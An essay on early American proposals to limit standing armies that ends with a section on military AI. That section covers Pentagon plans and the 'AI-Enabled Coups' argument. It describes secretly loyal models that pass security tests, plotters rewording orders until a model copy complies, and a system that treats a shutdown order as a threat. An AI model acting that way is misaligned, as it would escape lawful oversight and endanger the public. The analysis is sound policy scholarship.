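Congress enlarged the army three times in its first few years. The act of April 1790, published by GovInfo, provided for 1,216 enlisted men. In March 1791, Congress added a regiment of 912 through *An Act for raising and adding another Regiment to the Military Establishment*. A year later it authorised five infantry regiments of 960 men each and a battalion of artillery, so the authorised force roughly quadrupled in two years.

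The first two acts are hard to test against a two-thirds rule because Congress discussed them largely in private. According to the encyclopedia article *First Congress*, the House generally met in public but closed its doors for sensitive subjects such as Indian and military policy, and the Senate kept all its sessions closed. The frontier bill of 1792 is much easier to test because both houses' votes on it survive.

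Congress took up that bill after a coalition of Native nations routed General Arthur St. Clair's army in the Northwest Territory on 4 November 1791, causing about 900 casualties. The Washington administration asked for three more regiments of regulars, at an estimated total cost of a million dollars a year. Opponents in the House said that greedy settlers had provoked the war, that militia who knew frontier fighting did better than recruits from the cities, and that there was "scarcely a dollar in the Treasury." Supporters replied that militia fell apart after small setbacks and that only regulars could campaign far from home.

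On 30 January 1792 the opponents moved to strike out the three new regiments, and lost by 34 votes to 18. Two days later the House passed the bill by 29 to 19. The Senate passed it on 23 February by 16 to 11, as Voteview's *2nd Congress > Senate > Vote 20* shows. (Voteview is a database of votes in Congress.)

The table compares these votes with three later ones. For each, it shows the two-thirds target under Virginia's proposal, which counted members present, and under Lee's, which counted all members. The table assumes that everyone present voted, so Virginia's target would have been slightly higher if some members were present but did not vote.

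| Vote | For the army | Against | Two-thirds of those voting | Two-thirds of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 1 February 1792, to pass the frontier bill | 29 | 19 | 32 | 45 |
| Senate, 23 February 1792, to pass the frontier bill | 16 | 11 | 18 | 19 |
| House, 8 January 1793, against reducing the army | 36 | 20 | 38 | 46 |
| Senate, 20 June 1798, to extend the provisional army law | 16 | 5 | 14 | 22 |
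| House, 9 July 1798, to enlarge the army | 60 | 11 | 48 | 71 |

The 1792 bill would have failed in both houses under a two-thirds rule, by three votes in the House and two in the Senate. Even the 34 members who had saved the three regiments on 30 January were one short of two-thirds. This is a strong example for Hamilton's argument, because a minority could have blocked the bill when the country had just lost most of its army in the field and a clear majority in each house wanted to replace and enlarge it.

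But members behave differently when they know they need two-thirds, and these margins were small. The administration could have asked for two new regiments instead of three, or accepted tighter conditions. The act Congress finally passed already let the President discharge the new regiments early, or not raise them at all, if he judged it safe. Turning part of that discretion into a requirement might have satisfied a few doubtful members. The rule would probably have changed the bill without leaving the frontier undefended, though it might have added weeks of negotiation.

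A House vote in January 1793 shows what "kept up" could have meant. John Steele of North Carolina proposed reducing the army and repealing the frontier act, and the House refused by 36 to 20. The army survived because Steele could not win a majority against it. If "kept up" had required regular consent by two-thirds, his opponents would have needed 38 of the 56 votes to continue the army, and the 20 members who voted with him could have forced a reduction, or at least a bargain.

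#### War or peace in 1792

The larger vote applied only in a "time of peace," and Congress could have argued that the country was not at peace in 1792. Section 3 of that year's act, *An Act for making farther and more effectual Provision for the Protection*, required the government to discharge the three new regiments once the country was "at peace with the Indian tribes." This can only mean that the United States was not at peace with them when the act passed.

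Congress wrote those words when no two-thirds rule applied. If one had, the same majority would surely have cited them to pass the bill by an ordinary vote. It would have had a good case that the country was not at peace, after 900 casualties in one morning.

Some members thought otherwise. Senator William Maclay had objected to the earlier increase as a standing army in peacetime, and George Washington University notes that Congress authorised the additional regiment even though it had not declared war. The conventions had never said how to decide whether the country was at peace. If it was at peace whenever Congress had not declared war, then it was at peace throughout these campaigns, and the rule would have applied to every one of the acts.

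The act also brought the two existing regiments up to 960 men each, but its order to discharge soldiers at the end of the war covered only the three new regiments. Congress evidently meant to keep some regulars after the fighting stopped. The two older regiments were the real peacetime army, and a two-thirds rule would have affected them most.

The northwestern tribes made peace by the Treaty of Greenville in 1795, after General Anthony Wayne's victory at Fallen Timbers. After that, a majority would have found it harder to say that the country was at war. It would still have been possible, because the act spoke of "the Indian tribes" in general, and with so many nations on such a long frontier, someone could usually point to a conflict. In December 1792, for example, the House had debated an attack on five Cherokee towns in the south, which it rejected by 27 votes to 21.

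If Congress had called a doubtful situation a war, a soldier held for desertion might have challenged it in court by arguing that his regiment had no lawful existence. He would probably have lost if the judges had taken the view the Supreme Court took later. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Court accepted that a state of war with Germany still existed three years after the German surrender, and treated the ending of a war as a decision for Congress and the President. Under that approach, Congress would have had a say in when the rule restricting it applied.

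#### The army of 1798

In 1798 the United States was close to war with France, and the two countries' ships were soon fighting at sea, though neither side declared war. The Senate passed a bill extending the law on a provisional army by 16 votes to 5 (Voteview, *5th Congress > Senate > Vote 109*), and the House passed a bill to enlarge the regular army by 60 to 11 (Voteview, *5th Congress > House > Vote 104*). Both bills won more than two-thirds of the votes cast.

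Both would have failed if the rule had counted all members. By 1798 the House had grown to 106 seats and the Senate to 32. The 60 representatives who voted for the larger army were 85 per cent of those voting but only 57 per cent of the whole House. Under Lee's version, the measure would have failed because 35 members were absent, some of whom may have been ill or travelling home for the summer.

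July 1798 was also an unusually favourable moment for army bills. In May, the House had divided much more closely on the bill that created the provisional army. The Recorder's *1798*, a report from a Massachusetts newspaper, describes a majority well short of two-thirds. Under Virginia's rule, that bill would probably have failed unless the majority could claim that the country was no longer at peace.

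In the law enlarging the army, Congress described the situation differently. It authorised twelve regiments of infantry for as long as the "existing differences between the United States and the French Republic" continued. A dispute with a foreign power can last years without a battle, so if "existing differences" counted as an exception to peacetime, the rule would have restricted little.

On this evidence, the two-thirds vote would have bound Congress only loosely. When the country was plainly at peace, a majority would have had to negotiate with its opponents or do without new troops. In doubtful cases, which included most of the 1790s, a majority could have avoided the requirement by stating in the law that there was a war. The requirement would still have had some value, because members would have had to defend that claim to their voters. But the members who voted for the 1792 act made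 such a statement when nothing required it, and apparently were not embarrassed by it.

### Hungary's two-thirds rule

Hungary adopted a similar rule for moving troops across its border, though not for keeping an army. When the country left communism in 1989, it rewrote its constitution so that sending soldiers abroad or letting foreign troops in generally required the votes of two-thirds of the members of parliament. Soviet troops were still stationed in the country, so Hungarians had good reason to want broad agreement before any army crossed the border.

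The rule constrained the government in practice. In 2003 parliament approved sending about 300 soldiers to Iraq to serve in a transport unit. Shortly before their mandate ran out at the end of 2004, the government asked for three more months. A majority supported the extension, but the main opposition party refused, so the government fell short of two-thirds and the soldiers came home. The deadline mattered as much as the size of the vote, because if the original consent had been open-ended, the opposition would have needed a majority of its own to bring them back.

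Hungary also shows how a government can lawfully escape such a rule. After joining NATO in 1999, it needed a two-thirds vote even for routine troop movements that its allies expected. At the end of 2003, parliament amended the constitution to let the government alone approve movements based on NATO decisions, and it later added those based on European Union decisions. The new constitution, in force since 2012, keeps both exceptions but still requires a two-thirds vote of the members present for most other deployments.

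Hungarian politicians could make these exceptions because two-thirds of a single chamber can amend their constitution, and the party leaders who agreed that the rule was a nuisance already had those votes. Amending the American Constitution is much harder because three-fourths of the states must also approve, so an American majority would have had more reason to stretch the meaning of "peace" instead.

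## What were the limits on enlistment and on military law meant to prevent?

Supporters of the limits on enlistment and on military law feared that men who spent their lives in the army would stop thinking of themselves as citizens and would follow their officers against the rest of the country. Virginia's convention asked that nobody enlist for more than four years in peacetime, and George Mason's draft would also have made Congress renew the law on military discipline every two years. These limits were aimed at the soldiers themselves, while requiring a two-thirds vote would only have made it harder for Congress to keep an army.

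### Soldiers as a separate body

Much of this theory came from two European lawyers. The French judge Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that soldiers value courage and action above debate, so they will always look down on a legislature and respect their own officers. He thought an army had to answer to the executive because its business is action, so the safeguard had to come from who the soldiers were and how they lived.

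Montesquieu saw two ways to manage this. A country could enlist only men with enough property to answer for their conduct, and only for a year at a time, as early Rome did. If it instead kept a standing army of poor men, the legislature had to be able to disband the army at any time, and the soldiers had to live among the people, without separate camps, barracks or fortresses.

The English jurist William Blackstone adopted most of this advice in *Commentaries* (1765). He wanted soldiers to enlist only for a short time. He also suggested that the army dismiss a fixed number of men whenever terms came up for renewal and enlist others, so that "a circulation could be kept up between the army and the people." This would have been a large change, because British soldiers then usually enlisted for life. His ideal, in a passage reprinted in *From "Commentaries on the Law of England"*, was a citizen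 who "makes himself for a while a soldier."

Blackstone thought that harsh military law also cut soldiers off from other people. A court martial could sentence a man to death for sleeping at his post or disobeying a lawful command, in peace as well as in war, and the king could create further military crimes with lesser punishments. Blackstone called this "a state of servitude in the midst of a nation of freemen." Following Montesquieu, he warned that men come to hate people who have liberties they lack, and will gladly help to destroy those liberties. A short term of enlistment would reduce this danger, since a soldier who expects to be a civilian again in two years has his own reasons to care about civilians' rights.

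Thomas Jefferson saw something like a test of the theory in Paris in July 1789. His letters, published by Project Gutenberg, describe 25,000 to 30,000 troops, including foreign regiments, gathering in and around Paris and Versailles during the king's dispute with the new national assembly. The French Guards openly joined the crowd, as Montesquieu might have predicted. But the foreign soldiers, who had far fewer ties to Parisians, did little for the king either. About 5,000 of them stayed in camp while the crowd took weapons from the Invalides, 400 yards away, and some Swiss guards later changed sides. Jefferson did not report whether anyone had ordered the 5,000 to intervene.

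British soldiers living among the townspeople had caused resentment in Boston, which counts against the advice to avoid barracks. The Third Amendment's limit on quartering soldiers in homes also makes barracks more likely. Americans accepted Blackstone's view that soldiers should remain citizens, but they did not want to house them.

### What a four-year term would have done

Under Virginia's limit, every man who enlisted in peacetime would have been free to return to civilian life within four years. The government would have needed his agreement again to keep him longer, and it would have had to replace everyone who refused with new recruits to keep the army the same size.

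If nobody re-enlisted or joined, an army of 1,200 men whose four-year terms started at evenly spread dates would lose about 25 men a month, or 300 a year. It would have 900 men after one year, 600 after two and none after four. This would happen without Congress passing a law or an officer giving an order.

In practice some men would re-enlist. If a share *r* of them do so each time their terms end, and *R* new men join each year, the army eventually settles at

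4*R* / (1 − *r*).

If half the men re-enlisted and only 100 recruits joined each year, the army of 1,200 would shrink towards 800. The table shows what would keep it at 1,200, ignoring deaths and desertions.

| Share who re-enlist each time | New recruits needed each year | Men past their first term | Men with more than 12 years' service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 225 | 300 | 19 |
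| Half | 150 | 600 | 150 |
| Three-quarters | 75 | 900 | 506 |

The last two columns show the main weakness of the four-year limit, which is that it applied to each enlistment rather than to a man's whole career. A government that paid well enough could keep most of its soldiers for decades by re-enlisting them every four years, and end up with the separate body that Montesquieu feared. Virginia did not ask for Blackstone's "circulation", which would have prevented this, but only by turning away experienced men who wanted to stay.

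The right to refuse would also have worked slowly. If a general turned the army of 1,200 against Congress, about 75 men could lawfully leave in the next three months, and the other 1,125 would still be bound to serve. Refusal would matter more over several years, but the men who objected most would leave first, so the remaining army would be smaller and more willing to do what they had refused to do.

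Refusal to enlist did limit the size of the peacetime army, though, even without an amendment. According to the American Revolution Podcast's blog, Congress authorised a force of 1,273 in 1790, but low pay and poor conditions kept recruiters from filling it. The army had never exceeded 1,000 men before its defeat in 1791.

Virginia's wartime exception let men enlist for the length of a war but no longer, so they would have been free to leave as soon as peace came. This would have helped guard against wartime armies like Caesar's and Cromwell's, because an officer who wanted to keep such an army together could no longer have told his men that the law required them to stay. He could still have persuaded them to stay, especially if the government owed them money.

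Despite the exception, a man who enlisted for four years in peacetime could leave when his term ended, even if a war had started by then. The government could offer him a new term for the war, but on a natural reading of the text it could not extend the old one.

### Military law with an expiry date

Britain's mutiny acts also let Parliament limit the army by controlling military discipline. Forces News' *The 300-year-old rule that maintains the legality of Britain's Armed Forces* traces the first to 1689, when the Royal Scots mutinied after William and Mary replaced James II. Parliament responded by letting courts martial try and punish soldiers for mutiny and desertion, but only for a limited time.

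By Blackstone's day Parliament passed such an act every year. It covered joining a mutiny or failing to report one, deserting, corresponding with an enemy, striking a superior officer, and disobeying his lawful commands. The permanent law gave officers much less power to discipline soldiers. It made desertion in wartime a crime, but a jury in the ordinary courts had to try it.

If a mutiny act expired, officers would lose the power to punish their soldiers, but the soldiers would still have their weapons and would not automatically go home. Modern British law works the same way. The UK Government's *Armed Forces Bill* (2016) explains that the Armed Forces Act 2006 supplies the powers to enforce the duty to obey lawful commands. If Parliament did not renew the Act, the powers that maintain the forces "as disciplined bodies" would end, according to the UK Government's *Summary of the Armed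 Forces Bill 2021* (2021). A soldier might still have a duty to obey, but no court martial could punish him for refusing.

Letting military law expire helps against a ruler who depends on frightened soldiers, because he can no longer threaten them, but it does nothing about soldiers who follow their commander willingly. It could also leave the public facing thousands of armed men whom nobody could discipline, which gives even critics of an army a strong reason to vote for renewal.

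Macaulay's *History of England* (1855) describes how Parliament gave the Crown this power for a short period, then repeatedly renewed it when the danger continued, until familiarity reconciled the public to the once "odious" names of standing army and court martial. Frequent renewal also did not guarantee careful law. More than seventy years after the first act, Blackstone found the one then in force "in many respects hastily penned."

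In 1820, the renewal of the mutiny act still gave members of Parliament a chance to challenge the size of the army, as the debate in Hansard, Parliament's official report, shows. Lord Palmerston, the minister responsible, introduced that year's mutiny bill, which provided for an army of 92,224 men, not counting those in India. Lord Nugent moved to cut it by 15,000. He said that the country was in profound peace, and that ministers had called out 11,000 of the men while Parliament was not sitting, which he thought the Bill of Rights forbade. Palmerston replied that Parliament had since consented by voting money for them, and that Britain had more colonies to guard than in 1792.

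The House of Commons kept the larger number by 101 votes to 46. William Smith, who opposed it, thought Britain kept up such an army "partly from habit", having grown used to 7,000 men, then 18,000, then 35,000, then 70,000. Because of the yearly bill, a minister had to defend the army in public, as Hamilton expected would happen in America under the two-year funding limit, but the bill had not made the army smaller.

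Refusing money seems to have worked better. Nugent reminded the House that its refusal to continue the income tax some years earlier had made ministers replace their army estimates with lower ones. Members could use this power without causing a disaster because cutting taxes did not leave the existing soldiers undisciplined.

Britain has since made renewal less frequent. Parliament now passes a full act every five years, and in the years between, both Houses approve orders that each extend it by up to a year. The current authority runs out in December 2026, and renewing it is the main purpose of the UK Government's *Armed Forces Bill 2026* (2026). The bill also creates a Defence Housing Service, and Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* reports that the government lost a vote on it in the House of Lords that drew attention to military housing. The deadline still gives members of Parliament some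 leverage, though they now use it to improve soldiers' living conditions.

### The bargain that failed in Maryland

Maryland's Federalists came close to accepting both time limits in April 1788. The fullest account is an address by the losing side, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Elliot's Debates*. William Paca had tried to read his amendments before the vote on ratification, but delegates from eleven counties and two towns said one after another that their voters had sent them only to ratify. Paca voted to ratify anyway, expecting amendments to follow, and then presented his list again. This time the delegates agreed, by 66 to about seven, to appoint the committee of thirteen.

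The committee approved thirteen amendments, most of them unanimously and the rest by large majorities. Four concerned soldiers or the militia:

- No soldier could enlist for more than four years, except in wartime, and then only for the war.
- No mutiny bill could stay in force for more than two years.
- Soldiers could not live in private houses in peacetime without the owners' consent.
- Martial law could not apply to the militia except in war, invasion or rebellion.

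The committee rejected fifteen other proposals. These included a bar on the President commanding the army in person without Congress's consent, an exemption for people with religious objections to bearing arms, and a requirement that two-thirds of the members present approve a peacetime army. Paca's own list had asked for three-fourths, so the requirement's supporters had apparently lowered their demand before the committee rejected it.

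The members who had voted for ratification promised to support the approved amendments, in public and in private, until they became law. In return, most of them insisted that nobody put any other proposal to the convention. The minority offered to give up the army vote and all the other rejected amendments except three, which concerned marching the militia out of state, federal control of elections, and direct taxes. The committee refused those three by eight votes to five.

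Before that vote, while the committee was still sitting, a delegate had moved to discuss only what the committee submitted. When the convention sent for the committee, its majority decided to submit nothing, not even the amendments they had supported. Paca read the list of approved amendments aloud and explained why there was no report, but the delegates voted 47 to 27 to adjourn for good.

The address is partisan, and the minority who wrote it wanted readers to think the majority had broken its word. But they had little reason to exaggerate how much the Federalists had agreed to on armies. They complained that the limits on enlistment, quartering and mutiny bills were "the only checks that could be obtained," and thought them too weak.

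The committee's choices are consistent with the objection to minority rule that Thomas Hartley later made in the House. Under either time limit, a simple majority of Congress could raise an army of any size and keep it as long as the majority kept voting for the law and enough men kept enlisting. A two-thirds rule would have let a minority block the army. North Carolina's convention made a similar choice in 1789, when it dropped the two-thirds rule for armies and kept the four-year limit.

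A two-year mutiny bill would still have given opponents some power, because either house could have let military law expire by refusing to renew it. The Constitution already gave each house that power over the army's money, so Maryland's Federalists may have thought they were conceding little. They were willing to accept both limits, but abandoned them when keeping them meant risking a debate on the other proposals. The U.S. Senate rejected the four-year limit on enlistment the next year.

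### Jefferson's automatic disbandment

Jefferson's proposal for a time limit went further than Maryland's. In July 1788 he had told Madison that if no check could keep standing troops within safe bounds, the country should "abandon them altogether" and train the militia well. He proposed a check in his letter of 28 August 1789, extracted in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*. All federal troops "shall stand ipso facto disbanded" when the period for which Congress had last voted their pay and subsistence ended. *Ipso facto* ("by that fact alone") meant that nobody would have to order the disbandment.

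Blackstone had used the same Latin phrase about the British army, which he said was disbanded every year unless Parliament continued it. Jefferson, a lawyer, may have borrowed the phrase from him, but Jefferson tied the army's existence to its pay instead of to yearly renewal by Parliament.

Jefferson's clause would have added a good deal to the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Suppose Congress votes a regiment's pay up to 1 May 1792 and then cannot agree on more. Under the Constitution alone, the pay stops, but the regiment still exists and its soldiers are still bound by their enlistments. The clause would disband the regiment when the funding ended, so from 2 May its colonel would have no authority to give orders and a private who went home would not be a deserter.

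English history shows why the difference could matter. Under Charles II, Parliament voted money to disband an army, but ministers used it to keep the soldiers. The legal historian F. W. Maitland, in *Standing armies and martial law*, recounts that the Commons impeached two of those ministers, Seymour and Danby. Impeachment could punish them afterwards, but it did not end the army. James II then paid his troops out of his own income. Jefferson's clause would have made both practices plainly illegal, because no troops could have been kept without a current vote of pay from Congress, whoever was actually paying them.

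Soldiers who wanted to stay could still have ignored the clause's deadline, and men owed months of pay might have had good reason to. The clause also carried a military risk, since a quarrel over an unrelated part of the budget could have dissolved the frontier garrisons overnight. Jefferson was too confident in thinking his restrictions were "so guarded, as to hinder evil only," though Congress could have reduced the risk to the garrisons by voting the next period's pay well before the last one ended.

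The same article would have barred anyone not born in the United States from serving in its land forces, as an officer or a soldier, except during a foreign war. Jefferson had just watched foreign regiments surround Paris, so his worry about foreign troops is understandable. But the rule would also have excluded immigrants who had become citizens, at a time when the army could not find enough recruits. He did not say whether a war with a Native nation counted as foreign.

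Jefferson was not worried that Congress might refuse these limits, because he trusted Americans to adopt them "as soon as the degeneracy of our government shall render them necessary." This was the weakest part of his argument, since a degenerate government is the least likely to propose limits on its own army, and Article V gave Congress the main role in proposing amendments.

### Service without the limits

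For the first few years, Congress stayed within Virginia's proposed four-year limit, though no amendment required it. The act of April 1790 raised soldiers for three years, and the three regiments added in 1792 were also limited to three years. By 1802 the term was five years, under an act that Jefferson signed as President. Congress cut it to three in 1833 to reduce desertion, then returned it to five in 1838. Federal law in 2026 allows a first enlistment of up to eight years, twice Virginia's proposed limit.

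American military law briefly had an expiry date. The act of September 1789 kept the old Congress's articles of war in force for the troops, but only until the end of Congress's next session. The 1790 act continued the articles without a date. Congress wrote its own articles in 1806 and replaced them with the Uniform Code of Military Justice in 1950, and neither law had an expiry date. If Congress stopped funding the army today, a soldier who disobeyed an order could still face a court martial.

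Short enlistments had caused the Americans serious trouble in the Revolutionary War. Most of the soldiers besieging Boston in 1775 were free to leave by the end of the year, so George Washington had to replace one army with another while the British still held the town. He faced the same problem in December 1776, and after the victory at Trenton he offered ten dollars to each man who would stay another six weeks. Congress had already decided that autumn to enlist men for the whole war.

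Washington complained to Congress in February 1776 that recruits left just as they were becoming useful, and that officers had to relax discipline near the end of a term to win over the men they hoped to keep. Officers therefore needed their soldiers' consent, which was close to what supporters of short terms wanted but was a serious weakness for a general in the middle of a war.

His complaints are a stronger objection to Montesquieu's one-year term than to Virginia's limit. The men of 1775 and 1776 had enlisted for a year or less, and most of their terms ended at about the same time. Virginia would have allowed much longer terms, and an army that recruited steadily would have lost only a few men each month.

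Congress could still choose much shorter terms than Virginia's maximum, as it did in 1791. Much of General Arthur St. Clair's army that year consisted of levies, men enlisted for only six months. The campaign started late, and by late October some of the levies were demanding their discharge. A coalition of Native nations attacked the army on 4 November.

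## What changes when AI systems do the work of soldiers?

The proposals of 1788 assumed that an army consists of people, whom a government has to find, pay and keep. That is still mostly true. The Senate's defence spending bill for fiscal 2027 would provide nearly $1.1 trillion, including $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of service members and their families, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. But the American military already gives some of its work to AI systems and is reorganising to give them more.

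### What the military uses and what it plans

Some weapons have picked their own targets for decades. The U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find and fire at an incoming missile without a sailor approving each shot. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones that can steer themselves through the last part of an attack after jamming cuts the operator's signal.

Much of the newer military use of AI is in offices. Pentagon procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). A month later, the department launched a trial in which AI helps manage classified information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

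Choosing targets is closer to a soldier's work, and the evidence on it is weaker. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language item from a Russian state news agency, relays Western press reports about the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine. By this account, people initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a future move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The item also repeats reports that American planners chose targets in Iran with the Maven Smart System, running on Anthropic's AI model Claude. A Russian state outlet has reasons to play this up, but the item also quotes a Joint Chiefs of Staff spokesman defending the revision, so the revision is probably real.

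The United States plans to use military AI on a much larger scale. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). That month a Senate committee proposed a command for robot warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). In the summer Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put unmanned systems under a single manager (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command of his own.

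*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on an internal memo of 30 November, which says the command should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the memo says that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The department evidently means to start either way, though it would still need Congress to fund the machines.

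### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that they be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review most of these weapons before development and again before fielding.

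The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate levels," as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot even agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

A directive is also an internal order, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. So far, Congress has mostly required the department to keep it informed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons.

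The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to go further in its draft of the 2027 act, which it finished on 10 June 2026. By the Arms Control Association's account, the draft would put the review process into law and require each system to have:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or shut it down;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of how it selected its targets.

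The draft would also set up a database of failures and near misses. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but would let AI help target one. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that would keep people in authority over lethal force. But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these weapons, and the office that would test them faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

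A requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" has the same weakness as the declaratory clauses of 1788: it states a principle but lets whoever runs the army decide what that means in practice. A shutdown requirement is closer to Virginia's four-year enlistment limit because compliance with either can be checked. For a shutdown requirement, an inspector can test whether the machine can be stopped.

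Congress has also been writing rules for particular machines. The House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, December 2026) has sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. Neither this text nor the Senate committee's draft was law at the start of that month.

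### Six assumptions about soldiers

The delegates of 1788 rarely stated their assumptions about soldiers because every army they knew had the same features. Their safeguards still depended on those features.

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI systems? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The army recruits soldiers one by one | No. One trained model can run any number of machines | Nobody can keep the force small by declining to join, as Americans did in 1790 |
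| Soldiers cost wages | No, but machines, electricity and computing cost money | Spending moves from pay to equipment, which the two-year funding limit may not cover |
| An army takes months to raise | For machines, yes. For software, no | Congress can count drones, but may not notice what they have become able to do |
| Soldiers have families and opinions | They have no families, but training gives them something like opinions | Ties to the public disappear, and so do some private grievances |
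| Soldiers can refuse orders | Only if their training leads them to | Whoever controls the training largely controls the refusals |
| Soldiers leave | No. Machines wear out, but none goes home | A limit on enlistment has nothing to act on |

Alexander Hamilton relied on the third assumption when he argued that a dangerous army would take years to build, with several elections along the way. A large fleet of drones would also take years to build. But suppose the army already owns 10,000 of them, each with an operator who has to approve every shot. A software update that removed the approval step could turn them into an AI-operated force overnight, without any new purchases or recruits that might prompt questions in Congress.

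Replacing soldiers who have families and opinions with machines that have neither would have mixed effects. Montesquieu and Blackstone hoped that soldiers who lived among citizens would continue to care about citizens' rights, and machines have no such ties. But machines also would not share the officers' real grievance over back pay at the end of the Revolutionary War, when an anonymous writer urged them to keep their arms.

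A model has training instead of an upbringing, and its developer uses that training to shape how it responds to orders and to questions of right and wrong. The 1,000 men in a regiment were each brought up separately, but 1,000 machines running the same model share the same training, so they are much more likely to all obey or all refuse a given order.

### Refusal as a check on coups

Patrick Henry asked the Virginia convention who would obey an order to punish rulers who had an army behind them. A ruler who wants to use the army also needs soldiers who will obey him. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could reduce this need. Anyone who seizes a country by force has needed many people to help, or at least to stand aside. Those people can refuse, warn the intended victims or join the other side, so a plotter has to win over many of them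 first. If AI systems loyal to the plotter did the work instead, he could do without most of his supporters. A very small group, perhaps one person, could then carry out a coup even in an established democracy.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that openly answer to him alone. A developer could build secretly loyal systems that pass the military's security tests and later act for whoever planted the loyalty. Or a few officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

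A failed coup in 1961 supports the premise that refusal can matter. That April, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an order to disobey them. Many conscripts heard it on transistor radios and refused to follow the plotters, and the coup collapsed within days. The conscripts were young men serving a fixed term, much like the temporary soldiers Blackstone wanted.

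A little arithmetic shows why identical machines would be different. Suppose that each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 per cent chance of refusing to arrest members of Congress, and that each makes up his own mind. On average ten refuse, and the chance that nobody does is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. Ten men cannot stop a regiment, but any of them could warn Congress. Now suppose that 1,000 machines run the same model, that there is a 1 per cent chance it will refuse this order, and that every copy responds alike. There is a 99 per cent chance that no machine refuses and a 1 per cent chance that they all do.

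In practice, soldiers influence each other, as they did in Algeria, and copies of a model do not always respond the same way. But a plotter with machines has another advantage, because he can try the order on one copy in private, reword it until the copy complies, and then send that wording to the rest. An officer who sounded out his men this way would soon give the plot away.

#### How good a check is human refusal?

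Soldiers have often obeyed, which weakens the argument somewhat. Caesar's men crossed into Italy with him. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, and the army removed him and sent them in without him. Long before, Pulteney had warned the House of Commons that honest officers could expect this treatment. So AI would remove a check that works only some of the time. But plotters cannot tell in advance whether soldiers will obey, and that uncertainty probably deters some of them.

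Another objection is that machines still need people to repair, fuel and arm them, and those people could stop work. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could stage such a coup in 2026, when people still do most of the work, but it becomes less reassuring over time. A mechanic may not know what a drone will be used for tomorrow, and a strike would take days or weeks to ground a fleet that could surround the Capitol in an afternoon.

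A plotter might also face other AI-operated forces that he did not control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy their critical systems from several independent suppliers, partly so that a single hidden loyalty cannot compromise them all. The delegates of 1788 wanted state militias for a similar reason. The protection depends on the forces actually being independent, and putting them under a single command with a common software supplier would remove much of it.

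#### Could AI systems refuse unlawful orders?

The most promising objection is that developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to do this, so it is more a remedy they share than an argument against them. If the training worked, the uniformity of machines would become an advantage, since every copy would refuse.

A machine could be better than a soldier at refusing orders in one respect, because a commander could not use the threat of a court martial to make it obey. The commander would have to change the model itself, and other people might be able to detect or prevent the change.

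Training the model to refuse unlawful orders does not solve the problem, because whoever can retrain the model can remove the refusal. The law may also be unclear when it matters most. After a disputed election, two people might each claim to be commander in chief, each with lawyers and a court ruling in support, and a rule to obey lawful orders does not settle whose orders are lawful.

An AI system can also be wrong about the facts. A plotter could tell it falsely that armed rebels had taken over the legislature and that it had orders to rescue the members. Soldiers believe false reports too, but the conscripts in Algeria had radios, so they could hear news that did not come from their officers. An AI system that gets all its information through its commander has no other way to check what he says. An independent source of information would help against plotters, but it would also give an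 enemy another way to deceive the system.

Commanders will press for fewer refusals, because a machine that refuses a lawful order by mistake could get people killed. They are right to worry, since developers cannot yet fully verify what their training has produced. But if the military removes refusals whenever they are inconvenient, few will be left when someone attempts a coup.

### Obeying one person, or nobody

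An AI-operated force could be dangerous because it obeys one person too well, or because a flaw in its training gave it aims that nobody intended. If a developer trains a system to keep a base secure and rewards it only for that, the system might come to treat an order to shut down as a threat to the base. This could happen without anyone plotting it, and it might surprise even the developer.

An AI-operated force might obey too readily or not obey at all, and people in 1788 knew human versions of both dangers. Pulteney described an army that obeyed too well, and Brutus was at least as worried about officers who would refuse to disband. The second comparison is looser, because those officers knew what they wanted and Congress could have paid them. A badly trained system may be hard to bargain with because nobody may know what goal it is pursuing until it acts.

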